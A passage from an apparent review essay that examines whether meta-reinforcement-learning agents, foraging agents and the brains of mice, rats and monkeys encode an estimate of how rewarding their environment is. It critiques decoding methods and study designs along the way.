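| 4. Two-step planning task | One end state pays with probability 0.9, the other 0.1 | Fixed |
| 5. New pairs of pictures | One picture pays 1, the other −1 | Fixed |
| 6. Safe or risky lever | Safe lever pays 1; risky lever pays 4 with probability 0.125 or 0.5 | Varies: average 0.75 or 1.5 |

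The first simulation is a slight exception because the recovery rule makes some pairs of baselines slightly more rewarding than others. Under the formula above, a player who knew the baselines could earn about 0.43 per choice with the worst pair and 0.50 with the best. That is a small difference for a network to detect, and the analysis of the units did not test for it.

In the sixth simulation, one kind of episode is twice as rich as the other, and the agent learns which kind it is in from ten forced pulls before it chooses freely. The risky lever is better in every rich episode and worse in every poor one, so a unit that encoded "this world is rich" would behave exactly like one that encoded "the risky lever is better". Wang and Kurth-Nelson do not report decoding either signal.

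The sixth simulation does include an intervention. Its actor and critic are separate recurrent networks, and the actor receives the prediction error as an input in place of the reward. With the weights frozen, Wang and Kurth-Nelson subtracted 4 from this error each time the risky lever delivered its reward. The agent then chose that lever less often, as rats did when experimenters blocked their dopamine at the same moment. The signal therefore affects behaviour through the hidden state, but it shifts the preference for one lever, so the change is in that lever's value.

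This design also favours a different kind of mood variable. Once the critic's forecasts have risen to match a rich episode, the surprises average about zero. If the actor kept a running average of the surprises it receives, that average would resemble the momentum of Eldar and colleagues, and it would fade if the environment stayed rich.

Wang and Kurth-Nelson also present the 2016 study's bandit with independent payout probabilities, but their main plots of the hidden state come from the version in which the two probabilities sum to 1.

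### Networks compared with ideal players

Mikulik and colleagues used bandits that did vary in richness. They compared trained agents with Bayes-optimal agents, which make the best possible use of the evidence, on ten prediction tasks and four two-armed bandits, each lasting 20 steps. In the simplest bandit, they drew each arm's payout probability independently and uniformly between 0 and 1. Across ten training runs per task, the trained agents' behaviour was almost indistinguishable from that of the Bayes-optimal agents.

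Mikulik and colleagues compared the internal workings of the agent and the ideal player using a method from computer science called simulation. They fed both the same history of actions and rewards and recorded their internal states at every step. Then they trained a small separate network to translate the agent's states into the ideal player's, and another to translate in the opposite direction. In a good translation, the translated state is close to the real one and leads to equally good choices.

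Translating from the trained network to the ideal player worked well on both measures. Translating in the opposite direction sometimes produced the wrong choices. Mikulik and colleagues suspect that the networks keep details that the ideal player discards, such as the order in which outcomes arrived. One state of the ideal player would then correspond to several states of the network, with no information to determine which is right.

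The network's state therefore contains the information needed to calculate richness. If the agent has won three of four pulls on the left arm and one of four on the right, the ideal estimates of the arms' win rates are 4/6 and 2/6, and a researcher could use the network's state to calculate a richness of 0.5, the average of the two. But the arms are independent, so the ideal player has no use for richness, and the network's match with that player does not show that the network computes it.

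Kuo and colleagues applied the same method to a wider range of tasks and added a second kind of agent. Their standard agent has a recurrent layer followed by a narrow layer of 4 to 16 units, all trained on reward. In the second kind, the recurrent part learns only to predict the next observation and reward, and a separate policy network chooses actions from the narrow layer. On ordinary bandits, both kinds earned close to the optimum, but the prediction-trained agent's narrow layer matched the ideal belief state much better when the researchers translated between the two in both directions. Both agents have a narrow layer, so squeezing the information through a few units doesn't explain the difference.

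In harder tasks, the difference also affected behaviour. In one game with eleven arms and six pulls, one of the first ten arms gives a reward of 5 and the others give 1. The eleventh gives a tenth of the winning arm's number, so a reward of 0.3 means arm 3 is the winner. The best strategy is to pull the eleventh arm once and then the winner five times. The standard agent learned to pull the eleventh arm first but did not use the result consistently, while the prediction-trained agent learned the whole strategy. In another game, an agent listens for hints about which of two doors hides a tiger before opening one. Kuo and colleagues trained both agents with hints that were right 70% of the time and tested them with hints that were right 80% of the time. The prediction-trained agent came close to the optimum with an average score of about −16, and the standard agent averaged about −26.

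These results suggest that agents are more likely to develop a compact variable for richness if they also learn to predict what comes next, which mildly prompts them to form one. Training a standard agent's value output provides only part of this prompting, because the value output does not predict each next reward separately.

One of the tasks in the study comes close to a test of richness. Each of two arms switches between a good state, which pays with probability 0.9, and a bad state, which pays with probability 0.1. An arm has a 10% chance of switching at each step, and an episode lasts 300 steps, so richness moves between 0.1, 0.5 and 0.9 within a single episode. If $b_1$ and $b_2$ are the agent's probabilities that each arm is in its good state, its best estimate of richness is

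$$0.1 + 0.4\,(b_1 + b_2)$$

Richness is a weighted sum of the two beliefs, so if a linear decoder can read both beliefs from the hidden state, another can read richness equally well, even if the agent only uses the beliefs separately. Without new evidence, a belief loses about half its distance from 1/2 in three steps, so nothing here would reward a slowly changing estimate.

### Blocks of large and small rewards

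Of these experiments, the one that comes closest to comparing rich and poor environments uses a task in which the network makes no choices. Hennig and colleagues trained 12 networks, which learned only to predict reward, on a second task from research on mice. Each trial consists of an odour followed by a drop of liquid. Trials come in blocks of five, and the drops in a block are either all small (1 microlitre) or all large (10 microlitres). The network gets no signal of which kind of block has begun, so it has to infer this from the drops.

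After training, the networks' prediction errors closely matched those of a model that tracks the belief state exactly. In an example network, activity followed different paths in large-drop and small-drop blocks, and settled in a different region for each during the pause before the next odour. It stayed in the right region over the range of pauses used in training, but when Hennig and colleagues gave the network no input for long enough, it drifted to the same resting point in both cases. The memory of the block type therefore lasted about as long as the task required.

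Nobody built in this representation of a rich or poor environment, and by the test of content it is the best evidence in this group. It is weak evidence of slowness. One drop reveals the block, so the ideal belief about the block depends only on the latest drop, and a network could solve the task by remembering the size of the last reward until the next one arrives. There is also only one source of reward, so richness, expected value and the last reward all rise and fall together. The experiment cannot test breadth, because the network's only behaviour is its forecast.

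Hennig and colleagues also tested which properties of a network come from training. For one of their other tasks, they built networks with random recurrent weights and trained only the final readout. With suitably chosen random weights, these networks estimated value almost as well as fully trained ones, and a linear decoder could recover the true belief state from them. They differed from the trained networks in how long their activity lasted. In that task, the belief returns to its resting state about 15 steps after an odour if no reward comes, but the random networks took around 200 steps and held odours and rewards in memory for equally long. Fully trained networks held an odour in memory for longer than a reward, as the ideal belief does.

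The same comparison would help test whether agents learn to estimate richness. If they do, the estimate should fade faster after training in worlds that change often than in worlds that change rarely, whereas a random network's memory would be the same in both cases.

### Agents and people on four drifting arms

Richness varies gradually in a restless bandit, a game in which the payouts drift while the agent plays. Tuzsus, Brands and colleagues (2024), in *Exploration–Exploitation Mechanisms in Recurrent Neural Networks and Human Learners*, used a version with four arms and 300 trials. On every trial, each arm's average payout takes a random step and is pulled slightly back towards 50 points. The variance of the steps and the strength of the pull imply that each arm's average payout has a standard deviation of about 11 points. If the arms drift independently, the mean across the four has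 a standard deviation of about 5.5 points, and any departure from 50 shrinks by half in roughly 42 trials.

Tuzsus and colleagues compared 24 network designs and chose the one that lost the least reward, a gated recurrent network with random noise in its internal computations. Thirty copies of it played as well as 31 people on the same problems, but the median network changed arms on only 14.5% of trials, compared with 31.5% for the median person. People were drawn to uncertain arms, which the networks tended to avoid.

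The researchers then looked for two directions in the hidden state, one that best predicted the network's value output and one that best predicted whether it was about to change arms. Position along the value direction had a correlation of 0.97 with the reward just received. Its correlation with position along the switching direction was −0.80, so the networks tended to change arms when value was low. The activity patterns for the four choices also overlapped more at low values.

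It is hard to tell whether the value direction fails on slowness in this task, even though its correlation with the last reward is 0.97. A player that stays on one arm and averages its payouts as well as possible should give the latest payout only about 38% of the weight in its estimate. That estimate would still have a correlation of about 0.96 with the latest payout, because the arm's drift over the long run is much larger than the noise in each payout. The value direction could therefore be a copy of the last reward or a sensible average over several.

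The value direction is unlikely to be a pure measure of richness, because it correlates with the current arm's payouts much more strongly than the true average of the four arms would. That average would have a correlation of only about 0.47 with the last payout for a player that stays on one arm, and about 0.63 for a player that always holds the best arm.

The link with switching is the closest these bandit studies come to showing a signal about the whole environment, because it holds whichever arm the agent is on. But a simple habit of staying after a good payout and leaving after a bad one would also produce it, and Tuzsus and colleagues think the networks combine something like that habit with a strong tendency to repeat themselves. If an agent tracks richness, the other arms' recent payouts should affect its choice even when its own last payout is the same. After a payout of 45, for example,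 it has more reason to leave if the other arms have recently paid 60 than if they have paid 40. Even that result would be ambiguous in these tasks, because an agent that kept four separate arm values would behave the same way.

### Learning how much control the environment allows

Research on controllability suggests that agents do not always pick up environment-wide properties that matter for behaviour, although the volatility result suggests that they do. *Modelling cognitive flexibility with deep neural networks* (Sandbrink and Summerfield, 2024) reviews a study of a game called "observe or bet". On each trial, the agent can either observe the outcome of an option without earning anything, or bet on an option without seeing what it earns. Within a block, there is a fixed probability that the environment replaces the agent's chosen bet with a different action. The agent's efficacy is the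 degree to which its choices take effect.

Efficacy should change how the agent plays. Suppose one option gives an average reward of 0.8 and the other 0.2, a single observation reveals which is which, and a bet that goes astray lands on either option at random. A blind bet earns 0.5 on average, so the agent gives up 0.5 by observing instead. If no bets go astray, knowing the better option adds 0.3 to the average reward from each later bet, or 6 over 20 bets. If 95% of bets go astray, it adds only 0.3 over the same 20 bets, so the agent should bet without observing.

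Standard meta-RL agents, trained by reward alone, did not learn to adjust their play to their efficacy, meaning how much control they had. Agents that also learned to predict their efficacy, using one additional output unit, did adjust and performed much as people did. Efficacy appeared along the first two principal components of the hidden state in these agents but not in the reward-trained ones. This absence alone would be weak evidence, because a network can encode a variable outside the directions in which its activity varies most. Together with the failure to adapt, it suggests that the reward-trained agents did not infer their efficacy.

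So reward training may not produce an estimate even when the estimate would be useful. Richness may be easier to learn than efficacy, because each reward is direct evidence about richness and the agent receives rewards as an input. In the betting game, bets return no visible reward, and the agent has to learn efficacy by noticing mismatches between what it chose and what happened. That is a reason to expect different results for richness, but it is still a guess, because none of the studies above trains agents that act across richer and poorer worlds and then decodes richness from their hidden states.

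### What decoding cannot show

Suppose that someone does run that experiment and finds that a decoder can tell rich worlds from poor ones. The result could mean very little. Take a single unit with no training at all, which adds the latest reward to 90% of its previous activity:

$$h \leftarrow 0.9\,h + r$$

This unit's activity averages 8 in a world where the agent wins 80% of the time and 2 in a world where it wins 20% of the time. The activity has a standard deviation of about 0.9 around these averages, so a threshold at 5 would almost never misclassify a world once the unit has settled. The unit also integrates over roughly ten outcomes, which would help it pass a test of whether its activity changes slowly.

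Large random networks contain many units that behave somewhat like this one. Mikulik and colleagues call the general phenomenon a reservoir effect. An untrained recurrent network tends to produce a distinct pattern of activity for each history of inputs, so a flexible decoder can recover almost anything about the history. In their bandit tasks, the translation of states was often about as accurate before training as after it. Kuo and colleagues found the same for untrained recurrent layers and concluded that decoding alone cannot show that two representations are equivalent. At the very least, a study of richness should run its decoder on untrained copies of the same network and report the difference.

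The leaky unit above also measures earnings rather than richness. Once the agent has found a good machine, the unit's activity averages 9 whether the two machines pay with probabilities 0.9 and 0.1 or both pay with probability 0.9. Because agents usually earn more in richer worlds, a decoder trained on a mixture of worlds could rely on earnings and still score well, failing only on matched pairs like these.

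Even if a decoder passes both checks, the agent may not use the information the decoder finds. For both the volatility units and the value direction in the restless bandit, the evidence shows only that an internal variable and a behaviour change together. A third factor, such as a run of recent losses, could cause both changes.

As part of their simulation method, Mikulik and colleagues also built an artificial network state from the ideal player's state, put it through the trained network's output layer and checked the resulting choices. This is close to steering because it tests whether the network acts on information that researchers put into its state. To test for an estimate of richness, researchers could construct two states that differ only in how rich the world appears and compare what the agent does next. Translating from the ideal player to the network gave mixed results, so the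 method needs care. A constructed state may be one that the network never enters by itself.

The effect of such a push may also be brief. *Unraveling the Hidden Dynamical Structure in Recurrent Neural Policies* studied recurrent agents trained on mazes and simple video games, which kept their hidden state across repeated attempts at the same task. Once an agent had adapted, its hidden state settled into a repeating loop whose shape depended on the task. When disturbed, the hidden state briefly left the loop and then returned. An agent pushed towards "rich" in a poor world might likewise correct itself within a few steps, as its rewards contradicted the push. Experimenters would have to keep up the push or measure the response immediately. How quickly the agent recovered would indicate how much new evidence it takes to overturn the estimate.

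## Experiments with agents trained to forage

Most of the bandit agents encountered only environments that offered the same amount of reward. In a foraging task, moving the food patches further apart makes the environment poorer, and by the marginal value theorem the forager should then stay longer in each patch. An agent that does so behaves as if it knew how good its environment is. It could have learned this from past rewards, as a mood would require, or it could see how far away the next patch is.

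### Two patches at a variable distance

Wispinski, Butcher and colleagues (2022), in *Adaptive patch foraging in deep reinforcement learning agents*, trained agents in a flat simulated world 32 metres wide with two dome-shaped patches. An agent in a patch receives 1/30 of a point on the first step and about 1% less on each step after that, the same rate of decay as in the earlier worked example. It receives nothing outside the patches. When the agent enters one patch, the other refills. An agent that never left its first patch would collect about 3.3 points in an episode of 3,600 steps, while two visits of 100 steps each bring 4.2. The agent therefore has to learn to move back and forth between the patches and judge when to leave each one.

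For each training episode, Wispinski and colleagues drew the patch distance at random between 5 and 12 metres and kept it fixed throughout. The agent senses its surroundings with simulated lidar, a set of rays that each return the type, colour and distance of the first object they hit. A patch fades from white to black as its reward declines, so its colour indicates its current reward. These readings, together with the agent's last action and last reward, feed a layer of 256 recurrent units shared by an actor and a critic. The researchers trained twelve agents, three at each of four discount rates, for 120 million steps each and tested them at distances of 6, 8, 10 and 12 metres.

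The agents left a patch after about 122 steps on average, and they stayed about 9.6 steps longer for every extra metre. If the average stay goes with the average test distance of 9 metres, their departures looked roughly like this:

| Patch distance | Steps in the patch | Share of the starting reward left at departure |
|---|---|---|
| 6 m | 93 | 39% |
| 8 m | 112 | 33% |
| 10 m | 131 | 27% |
| 12 m | 151 | 22% |

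In the poorer worlds, the agents let the reward rate fall lower before leaving a patch. The theorem prescribes this behaviour, and an estimate of favourability would produce it.

Compared with the theorem's optimum, the agents stayed about 16 steps too long. Discounting explains most of the excess. Leaving means giving up reward now for a fresh patch later, and an agent that values later rewards less should put off leaving. With a discount factor $\gamma$ per step, the best moment to leave comes when

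$$r(n) = (1-\gamma)\,\gamma^{t}\,V_{\text{fresh}}$$

where $r(n)$ is the reward for staying one more step, $t$ is the length of the journey and $V_{\text{fresh}}$ is the discounted value of arriving at a full patch. In the earlier worked example, a discount factor of 0.99 moves the best leaving time for a 50-step journey from about step 86 to about step 108.

Wispinski and colleagues used simulation to find the best time for their discounting agents to leave a patch. They compared leaving at once with leaving one step later, each followed by 5,000 steps of regular shuttling. By this benchmark, the agents stayed 0.9 steps too long on average, which is not statistically distinguishable from zero. A discounting agent therefore needs a forecast of what leaving is worth, rather than the average reward rate itself. The forecast approaches that rate only as $\gamma$ approaches 1.

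The agents were near-perfect on average, but they stayed too long at 6 and 8 metres, left too early at 12 metres and were about right at 10, so they adjusted to distance less than they should have. An agent would behave this way if it was unsure of the current distance and leaned towards the average of its training worlds, or if it had not finished learning.

### Activity that rises until the agent leaves

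Wispinski and colleagues looked in the agents for a process that researchers often use to model animal decisions, in which evidence for leaving accumulates step by step until it reaches a threshold and the animal leaves. The animal may stay longer because the evidence accumulates more slowly or because more evidence is needed to reach the threshold.

The analysis covered one agent's recurrent units over 3,790 patch visits and concentrated on one example unit and the second-largest principal component, which held about 14% of the variance. At any one distance, the patch declined identically on every visit, but the agent left sometimes earlier and sometimes later. Activity rose more steeply at the start of visits that ended early, as the model predicts, but the relationship was weak. In the example unit at step 20, the correlation between the steepness of the rise and how late the agent left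 was −0.12, so one accounts for less than 2% of the variation in the other.

The steepness of the rise did not change significantly with the distance between patches, but the total rise between entering and leaving was larger when the patches were further apart. (The paper states in one sentence that the agents stay longer when journeys are shorter, but in its data they stay longer when journeys are longer.) Wispinski and colleagues conclude that distance moves the threshold. They liken this to a proposal that foragers set their threshold by a moving average of past rewards. If the agent did that, it would be using an estimate of how favourable its environment is.

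A simpler account fits the comparison between distances equally well. A unit whose activity matched the darkness of the patch, from 0 for white to 1 for black, would rise equally fast at first in every world, because all patches fade at the same rate. It would reach about 0.61 by departure at 6 metres and 0.78 at 12 metres, because the agent stayed longer at 12 metres. The unit would therefore show the same steepness and a larger total rise without a threshold or an estimate of anything beyond the current patch. It would not explain the steeper rises before early departures, but these account for little of the agent's behaviour.

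The component itself also fits the threshold account poorly. If a fixed threshold triggered departures, activity should reach the same level at every departure, whether the visit was short or long, but the component's level at departure differed between nearly all the groups of shorter and longer visits. The example unit fit the prediction better, since only the latest departures differed from the rest. The researchers picked the component after an exploratory search for features of earlier monkey recordings, so its resemblance to those recordings is weaker evidence than if they had specified the component in advance.

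Increasing the component partway through a visit would help separate the two accounts. If the component accumulates evidence for leaving, the increase should make the agent leave early. Wispinski and colleagues did not alter the agent's activity, so the component's causal role is unknown.

### The comparison with monkeys

Recordings reported in *Neuronal basis of sequential foraging decisions in a patchy environment* (Hayden, Pearson and Platt, 2011) inspired this analysis. Hayden and colleagues recorded neurons in the dorsal anterior cingulate cortex, an area linked to reward monitoring, while macaques repeatedly decided whether to stay with a depleting resource. The neurons responded at each decision to stay. Within a patch, their responses grew until they reached a threshold, and then the monkey left. The threshold was the same for all departures with a given travel time. According to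 the review *Foraging optimally in social neuroscience*, the neurons reached the threshold soonest on the visits that ended earliest.

In the monkeys, longer travel times raised the threshold, as they appear to have done in the artificial agent, and also made the neurons' responses grow more slowly. The slower growth matters more for a theory of mood, because it means that travel time affected the neurons well before the monkeys left, as one would expect if a background sense of the environment influenced every decision along the way. In the artificial agent, the correlation between distance and the steepness of the growth was about −0.02 in both the unit and the component. This is the same direction as in the monkeys, but with thousands of visits in the data, any real effect must be tiny.

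Hayden and colleagues describe the monkey neurons as signalling the relative value of leaving a patch, which depends on how depleted the patch is as well as on the journey to the next one. The neurons could therefore respond identically to a nearly empty patch in a poor environment and a half-full patch in a rich one. This means they also don't measure richness, and their activity would fail the test of content, although they may receive an estimate of favourability from elsewhere in the brain.

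Work on mice suggests a more slowly changing internal state. Bukwich, Campbell and colleagues (2025), in *Competitive integration of time and reward explains value-sensitive foraging decisions*, gave mice a virtual foraging task. Their models explain the animals' choices by combining elapsed time and rewards, which have opposite effects. A slowly varying hidden state, which they call patience, scales the whole process. A mood should also change slowly, but a state can drift slowly for reasons unrelated to how good the environment is.

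The artificial agent might have something similar, and the existing data could show whether it does. The agent's rises were steeper on some visits than on others at the same distance. Neighbouring visits should have similar steepness if a slowly changing internal state causes these differences, but steepness should be mostly unrelated from one visit to the next if the cause is random variation in the agent's movements.

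### Seeing richness and remembering it

In this task, rich and poor worlds differ only in the distance between patches, which the agent can sense directly. The agent whose activity Wispinski and colleagues analysed had rays in every direction, so it could often detect the other patch from its own. It could also tell how much reward its current patch was giving from the colour and the last reward. Such an agent could learn a fixed rule for which colour to leave at, given the distance it sees, without any memory of past rewards.

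The agents in the behavioural tests saw only a 90-degree field in front of them, and they behaved much the same. They might have had to remember the distance between patches while facing away from the other patch. But they could learn it from one journey, and it stayed fixed for the rest of the episode. Mice in Hennig and colleagues' task could similarly learn the type of block from a single drop of liquid. The agents therefore did not need a variable that integrates over many outcomes, and their adaptation is not evidence of a slowly changing one.

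The start of each episode could show which source of information the agents used. An agent that relies on a moving average of rewards should treat its first patch the same way at every distance and then adjust over several visits, whereas one that sees the distance can adjust from the first visit. Wispinski and colleagues pooled the visits, so their results do not distinguish these possibilities. If a control agent without recurrent units adapted its stays equally well, the adaptation would not depend on memory.

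The analysis of the recurrent units was also unlikely to detect a favourability estimate. The obvious sign of one would be activity that stays at one level throughout a rich episode and at another throughout a poor one. A constant difference like this doesn't affect the total rise, because it cancels when the level at entry is subtracted from the level at departure, and it doesn't affect the steepness either. The agent could therefore have had a clear signal that patches were far apart without either measure showing it.

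Such a signal might still encode only the distance between patches. Comparing two environments could test this. In one, patches start at a reward of 1 per step and lie 50 steps apart. In the other, they start a third higher and lie 100 steps apart. If rewards decay at the same rate in both, the best average reward rate is about 0.42 per step in each. A signal that tracks this average should be equal in the two environments, while a signal for distance should differ.

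The task can't test whether an estimate of richness affects a broad range of behaviour, because only the decision to leave a patch has a reason to change with richness. The agent could also move, turn, jump and crouch, but movement carried no penalty, so hurrying between patches was best in every world. An animal, by contrast, might hurry more in a rich world because its time is worth more there.

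### ForageWorld

An agent relies more on memory when it cannot see most of its world. *Deep RL Needs Deep Behavior Analysis* (Simmons-Edler, Berg and colleagues, 2025) introduces ForageWorld, a 96 by 96 grid in which the agent sees only the 9 by 11 squares around it. The agent eats cows, which gather in scattered patches that shrink as it feeds. Lakes provide water, predators chase the agent, and it has to sleep to recover its energy. Each episode takes place in a newly generated arena and usually lasts until the agent dies. The agent has 512 recurrent units, and the researchers froze its weights in the test arenas.

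Agents without recurrent units, which provide memory, got stuck in small loops and died much sooner than agents with them. The recurrent agents explored in widening loops around the starting point and later walked directly between patches they had already found. Simmons-Edler and colleagues fitted a statistical model to 7,978 choices that five agents made about which patch to revisit. The agents preferred patches where they had seen many cows and patches they had visited recently, and they tended to avoid those where they had met predators.

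In a later article with the same title, Simmons-Edler, Badman and Rajan (2026) write that the agent tracks the depletion and abundance of food patches in working memory. The agent's choices support this, but they are the only evidence, because the researchers did not decode abundance from the recurrent units. The choices also concern individual patches. An agent can rank ten patches from best to worst without estimating how good the arena is as a whole, just as a bandit player can keep a separate value for each machine.

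The researchers did decode the agent's position relative to its starting point, using a linear decoder that worked up to 50 to 100 steps into the past and the future. This worked only in agents that were also trained to predict their own position. Without that objective, decoding fell to chance, and the agents did worse in large arenas. Knowing its position would evidently have helped the agent, yet training on reward alone did not produce a representation that a linear decoder could find. As with efficacy in the "observe or bet" game, agents seem to have formed a useful estimate only when training also required them to predict it.

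Reward is a poor guide to richness in ForageWorld. The reward on each step depends on the agent's health, food, water and energy, each of which counts as either above or below half of its maximum:

$$R = 0.1\,\big(1 + \text{the sum of four terms, each } +1 \text{ above half and } -1 \text{ below}\big)$$

An agent with all four levels above half receives 0.5 per step, and one that is short of food alone receives 0.3. Food beyond the halfway level adds no reward. An agent that keeps all four levels above half will therefore earn the same in an arena with plenty of food as in one with little, and its average reward rate will be a poor measure of how much food there is. Abundant food matters mainly because it makes the agent less likely to starve later.

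The food level raises another difficulty because it depends on the environment and changes slowly, rising when the agent eats and draining over many steps. It also affects the agent's behaviour. When Simmons-Edler and colleagues sorted the agents' movements into short-range, mid-range and long-range modes, the food level was among the best predictors of a switch between modes, along with predators and nearby cows. Because the agent receives its food level as an input at every step, a decoder that seemed to find richness in the recurrent units might only have found a copy of this number.

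An effect of reserves on behaviour is closer to hunger than to mood. In *Emergence of Internal State-Modulated Swarming in Multi-Agent Patch Foraging System* (Chaturvedi, El-Gazzar and van Gerven, 2025), for example, a group of foragers shared an evolved recurrent policy. When the food patches were removed, the foragers gathered together, and did so more strongly the less food they had stored. A forager can be hungry in a rich world after fleeing a predator, or full in a poor world after eating, so a test for mood would have to compare agents with equal reserves in rich and poor worlds.

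ForageWorld would suit such a test better than the two-patch task because its agents show a wider range of behaviour. They explore, sleep, make tools and avoid predators, and a favourability estimate could affect all of these. However, the main experiments don't deliberately vary the richness of the arenas. The researchers tried limits of 48, 72 and 108 cows per arena, then used 108 for all the main experiments. Training agents on arenas with different limits would create rich and poor worlds that the agents have to tell apart by exploring. The researchers already log the recurrent activity, the food level and the number of cows in view at every step, which is most of the data the analysis would need.

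### Foragers that learn a model of their world

In the bandit studies, agents that also learned to predict their next observation formed more compact beliefs than agents trained on reward alone, so a forager that learns to predict its environment is a promising place to look for a favourability estimate. *World Models Unlock Optimal Foraging Strategies in Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Fonseca, Ríos and colleagues, 2025) trained such a forager with DreamerV2, a method in which the agent learns a model of its environment and improves its policy on sequences that the model generates. The paper compared DreamerV2 with PPO and R2D2, two common methods that learn without such a model.

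The task again has two patches with a decaying reward, this time in a two-dimensional game that the agent sees through a small window. The patches lie 3, 5, 7 or 9 squares apart. At the usual rate of decay, the best stay according to the theorem is about 24 steps for the shortest distance and 40 for the longest. DreamerV2's stays were close to the optimum at all four distances but tended to be slightly too long. PPO stayed far too long and wandered on its way between patches. It stayed longest at the shortest distance, where the best stay is shortest. R2D2 did not learn the task.

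Fonseca and colleagues conclude that the ability to anticipate drives efficient foraging more than reward maximisation does. Their comparison is too uneven to establish this. They trained each method for 1.5 million steps without tuning, whereas the twelve agents of Wispinski and colleagues, which had no world model, came close to the discounted optimum after 80 times as many steps. The PPO and R2D2 agents in the comparison also did not receive their previous reward as an input. The results are better read as evidence that a world model lets an agent learn to forage from much less experience.

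The adaptation to distance is even weaker evidence for an internal estimate here than in the earlier study. The agents were trained and tested on the same four maps, so an agent could learn to recognise each map and store a leaving time for it in its weights. The patches also change colour as they run down, so the agent can see how much remains.

Fonseca and colleagues let the DreamerV2 agent's model generate sequences of 50 steps and found that it predicted both how a patch would run down and the layout of the map. They also projected 20,000 of the agent's internal states onto a plane and coloured each by the future reward the agent predicted from it. Predicted reward was high when plenty was left in the patch and low when the agent could not see the other patch. These predictions estimate the value of the agent's immediate situation, so they change within a single visit as the patch runs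 down, whereas an estimate of the environment's richness should hold steady from one visit to the next.

The researchers did not test whether the states encoded the average reward rate. They also projected only one of the two parts of DreamerV2's internal state, the part that combines the current image with what the agent remembers. The other part is recurrent and carries the memory from step to step. A slowly changing estimate would most likely be in the recurrent part, so it could show up in the projection only indirectly.

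## Recordings from the animal brains these models are meant to explain

If the prefrontal cortex works as a meta-RL system, as Wang and Kurth-Nelson proposed, then finding an estimate of how favourable the environment is there would be a reason to expect one in trained agents. Neuroscientists have found brain signals that track recent reward, whatever the animal chose. Some of the clearest are outside the areas that researchers usually compare with meta-RL agents, and it is doubtful how much any of them implies about an artificial network.

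### Slow and fast learning in mice

The most direct test of the proposal comes from the orbitofrontal cortex, the part of the prefrontal cortex just above the eyes. In *Meta-reinforcement learning via orbitofrontal cortex*, Hattori, Hedrick and colleagues (2023) trained thirsty mice to choose between two water spouts. On each trial, a drop became available at one spout with probability 0.6 and at the other with probability 0.1 (0.525 and 0.175 in some blocks), and it stayed there until the mouse collected it. The better side changed every 60 to 80 trials without warning. Over many daily sessions, the mice learned to favour the side that had given water more often in recent trials.

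To test whether this learning depended on changes in synapses, the connections between neurons, the researchers used a light-activated molecule that blocks an enzyme synapses need to become stronger. They activated it in the orbitofrontal cortex for three seconds after every choice, for 30 sessions. These mice learned to use their reward history more slowly than littermates without the blocker. In mice that had already mastered the task, blocking the enzyme on alternate days made no detectable difference. Strengthening synapses therefore helped the mice learn the skill, but they did not need it to use the skill within a session. Other kinds of synaptic change, which the molecule does not block, could still have contributed.

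Hattori and colleagues silenced the area between choices on about 13% of trials. After silencing, the mouse largely ignored past rewards in its next choice and followed its habitual bias to one side. They also trained five recurrent networks on the same task, with the weights frozen during each 500-trial session. Silencing 30% of the units made the networks' choices depend less on history too. Jensen cites the mouse results as support for the meta-RL account of the prefrontal cortex.

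A decoder could read three quantities from the mice's neurons throughout the seven or more seconds before the next choice: the difference between the two spouts' values, their sum, and the value of the spout the mouse had last chosen. The sum is the closest to an estimate of richness, and Hattori and colleagues describe it as reflecting state value and motivation. But the two spouts' reward probabilities added up to 0.7 in every block, so the sum of the values changed mainly because lucky or unlucky trials changed the mouse's estimates.

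The decoder was also unlikely to detect a mood. Neural activity and value can both drift over a session and appear related by accident, so the researchers decoded only changes between neighbouring trials. This precaution would also have removed most of a signal as slow as an average over 50 trials, which moves by no more than about 0.02, on a scale from 0 to 1, after any single outcome.

After a trial in which neural activity was silenced, the mice largely went back to relying on past rewards on the following trials, so some record of those rewards must have survived outside the silenced activity. A recurrent network with frozen weights, by contrast, keeps its record of past rewards only in its activity.

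### Rats that learn when a patch refills

Sun, Comrie and colleagues (2026), in *Meta-learning is expressed through altered prefrontal cortical dynamics*, recorded from the medial prefrontal cortex of four rats as they learned a more abstract rule in a maze with three patches, each with two reward ports. The chance of reward in a patch fell while a rat went back and forth between its ports, and recovered once the rat moved to another patch. In early sessions, the rats tended to stay in a patch until its rewards ran out. A week later, they often made a short visit to a poorer patch and then went back to the best one, even when the short visit had been rewarded.

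The researchers tracked a quantity they call switch value, which compares the best of the other patches with the current one. Few neurons seemed to be devoted to it. Many fired at a particular stage of the run between ports, and value increased or decreased this firing. Sun and colleagues call this mixed coding. It suggests that a favourability estimate in an artificial agent may have no unit of its own, so researchers should look for it in patterns across many units.

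Early on, a reward lowered the switch value that a decoder read from the neurons, making the current patch look better. Once the rats had learned the rule, the decoded value rose even after a reward, as it should if the patch is about to run down. In three of the four rats, the switch value also came to drop sharply when the rat re-entered a patch it had earlier depleted, before the rat found out whether the port would give a reward.

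This activity cannot be a copy of the last reward, but it doesn't measure richness either, because switch value is a comparison between patches. A rat gains as much by leaving a patch worth 0.5 for one worth 0.8 as by leaving a patch worth 0.2 for one worth 0.5. Raising the value of every patch by the same amount leaves switch value unchanged, just as adding the same amount to every input leaves the output of the softmax function unchanged.

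### Rich and poor blocks

Experiments with rats that wait for water vary how rich the environment is. The rat hears a tone that indicates how much water is on offer, then waits for an unpredictable time and can give up at any point. Constantinople (2026) explains that rats in the poor state could expect only one to three drops, so three drops was a large reward, and that they waited less time for three drops in the rich state. This behaviour is optimal under foraging theory.

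The rats changed their waiting times immediately after a single reward that revealed a change of state, so the estimate behind this behaviour is fast and resembles the block memory in Hennig and colleagues' networks more than a mood. Inactivating the orbitofrontal cortex made the rats worse at inferring the state. *The orbitofrontal cortex updates beliefs for state inference* reports that this area showed belief updating only in rats that inferred the state, not in rats that used other strategies.

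In data from 291 rats, *Distinct value computations support rapid sequential decisions* found that the value of the environment influenced both how long a rat waited and how soon it started its next trial. The paper attributes the two decisions to different value computations, which suggests two estimates of the environment. The theory of mood also calls for an effect on both decisions, but from a single estimate.

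Jeong, Zsembik and colleagues (2026), in *Memory erasure by dopamine-gated retrospective learning*, used a task with no choices or cues. Four mice received drops of sucrose at random times, on average every 15 seconds in some blocks and every 75 seconds in others, while the researchers imaged about 4,000 orbitofrontal neurons. Many neurons differed between the two kinds of block, either in their background activity or in their response to each drop, and one group's responses adjusted quickly to the current reward rate. Jeong and colleagues suggest that this group may either estimate the reward rate directly or store how likely another reward is once one has arrived. The mice licked about equally in both kinds of block, so the experiment doesn't show that this signal changed their behaviour.

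### Global reward state in monkeys

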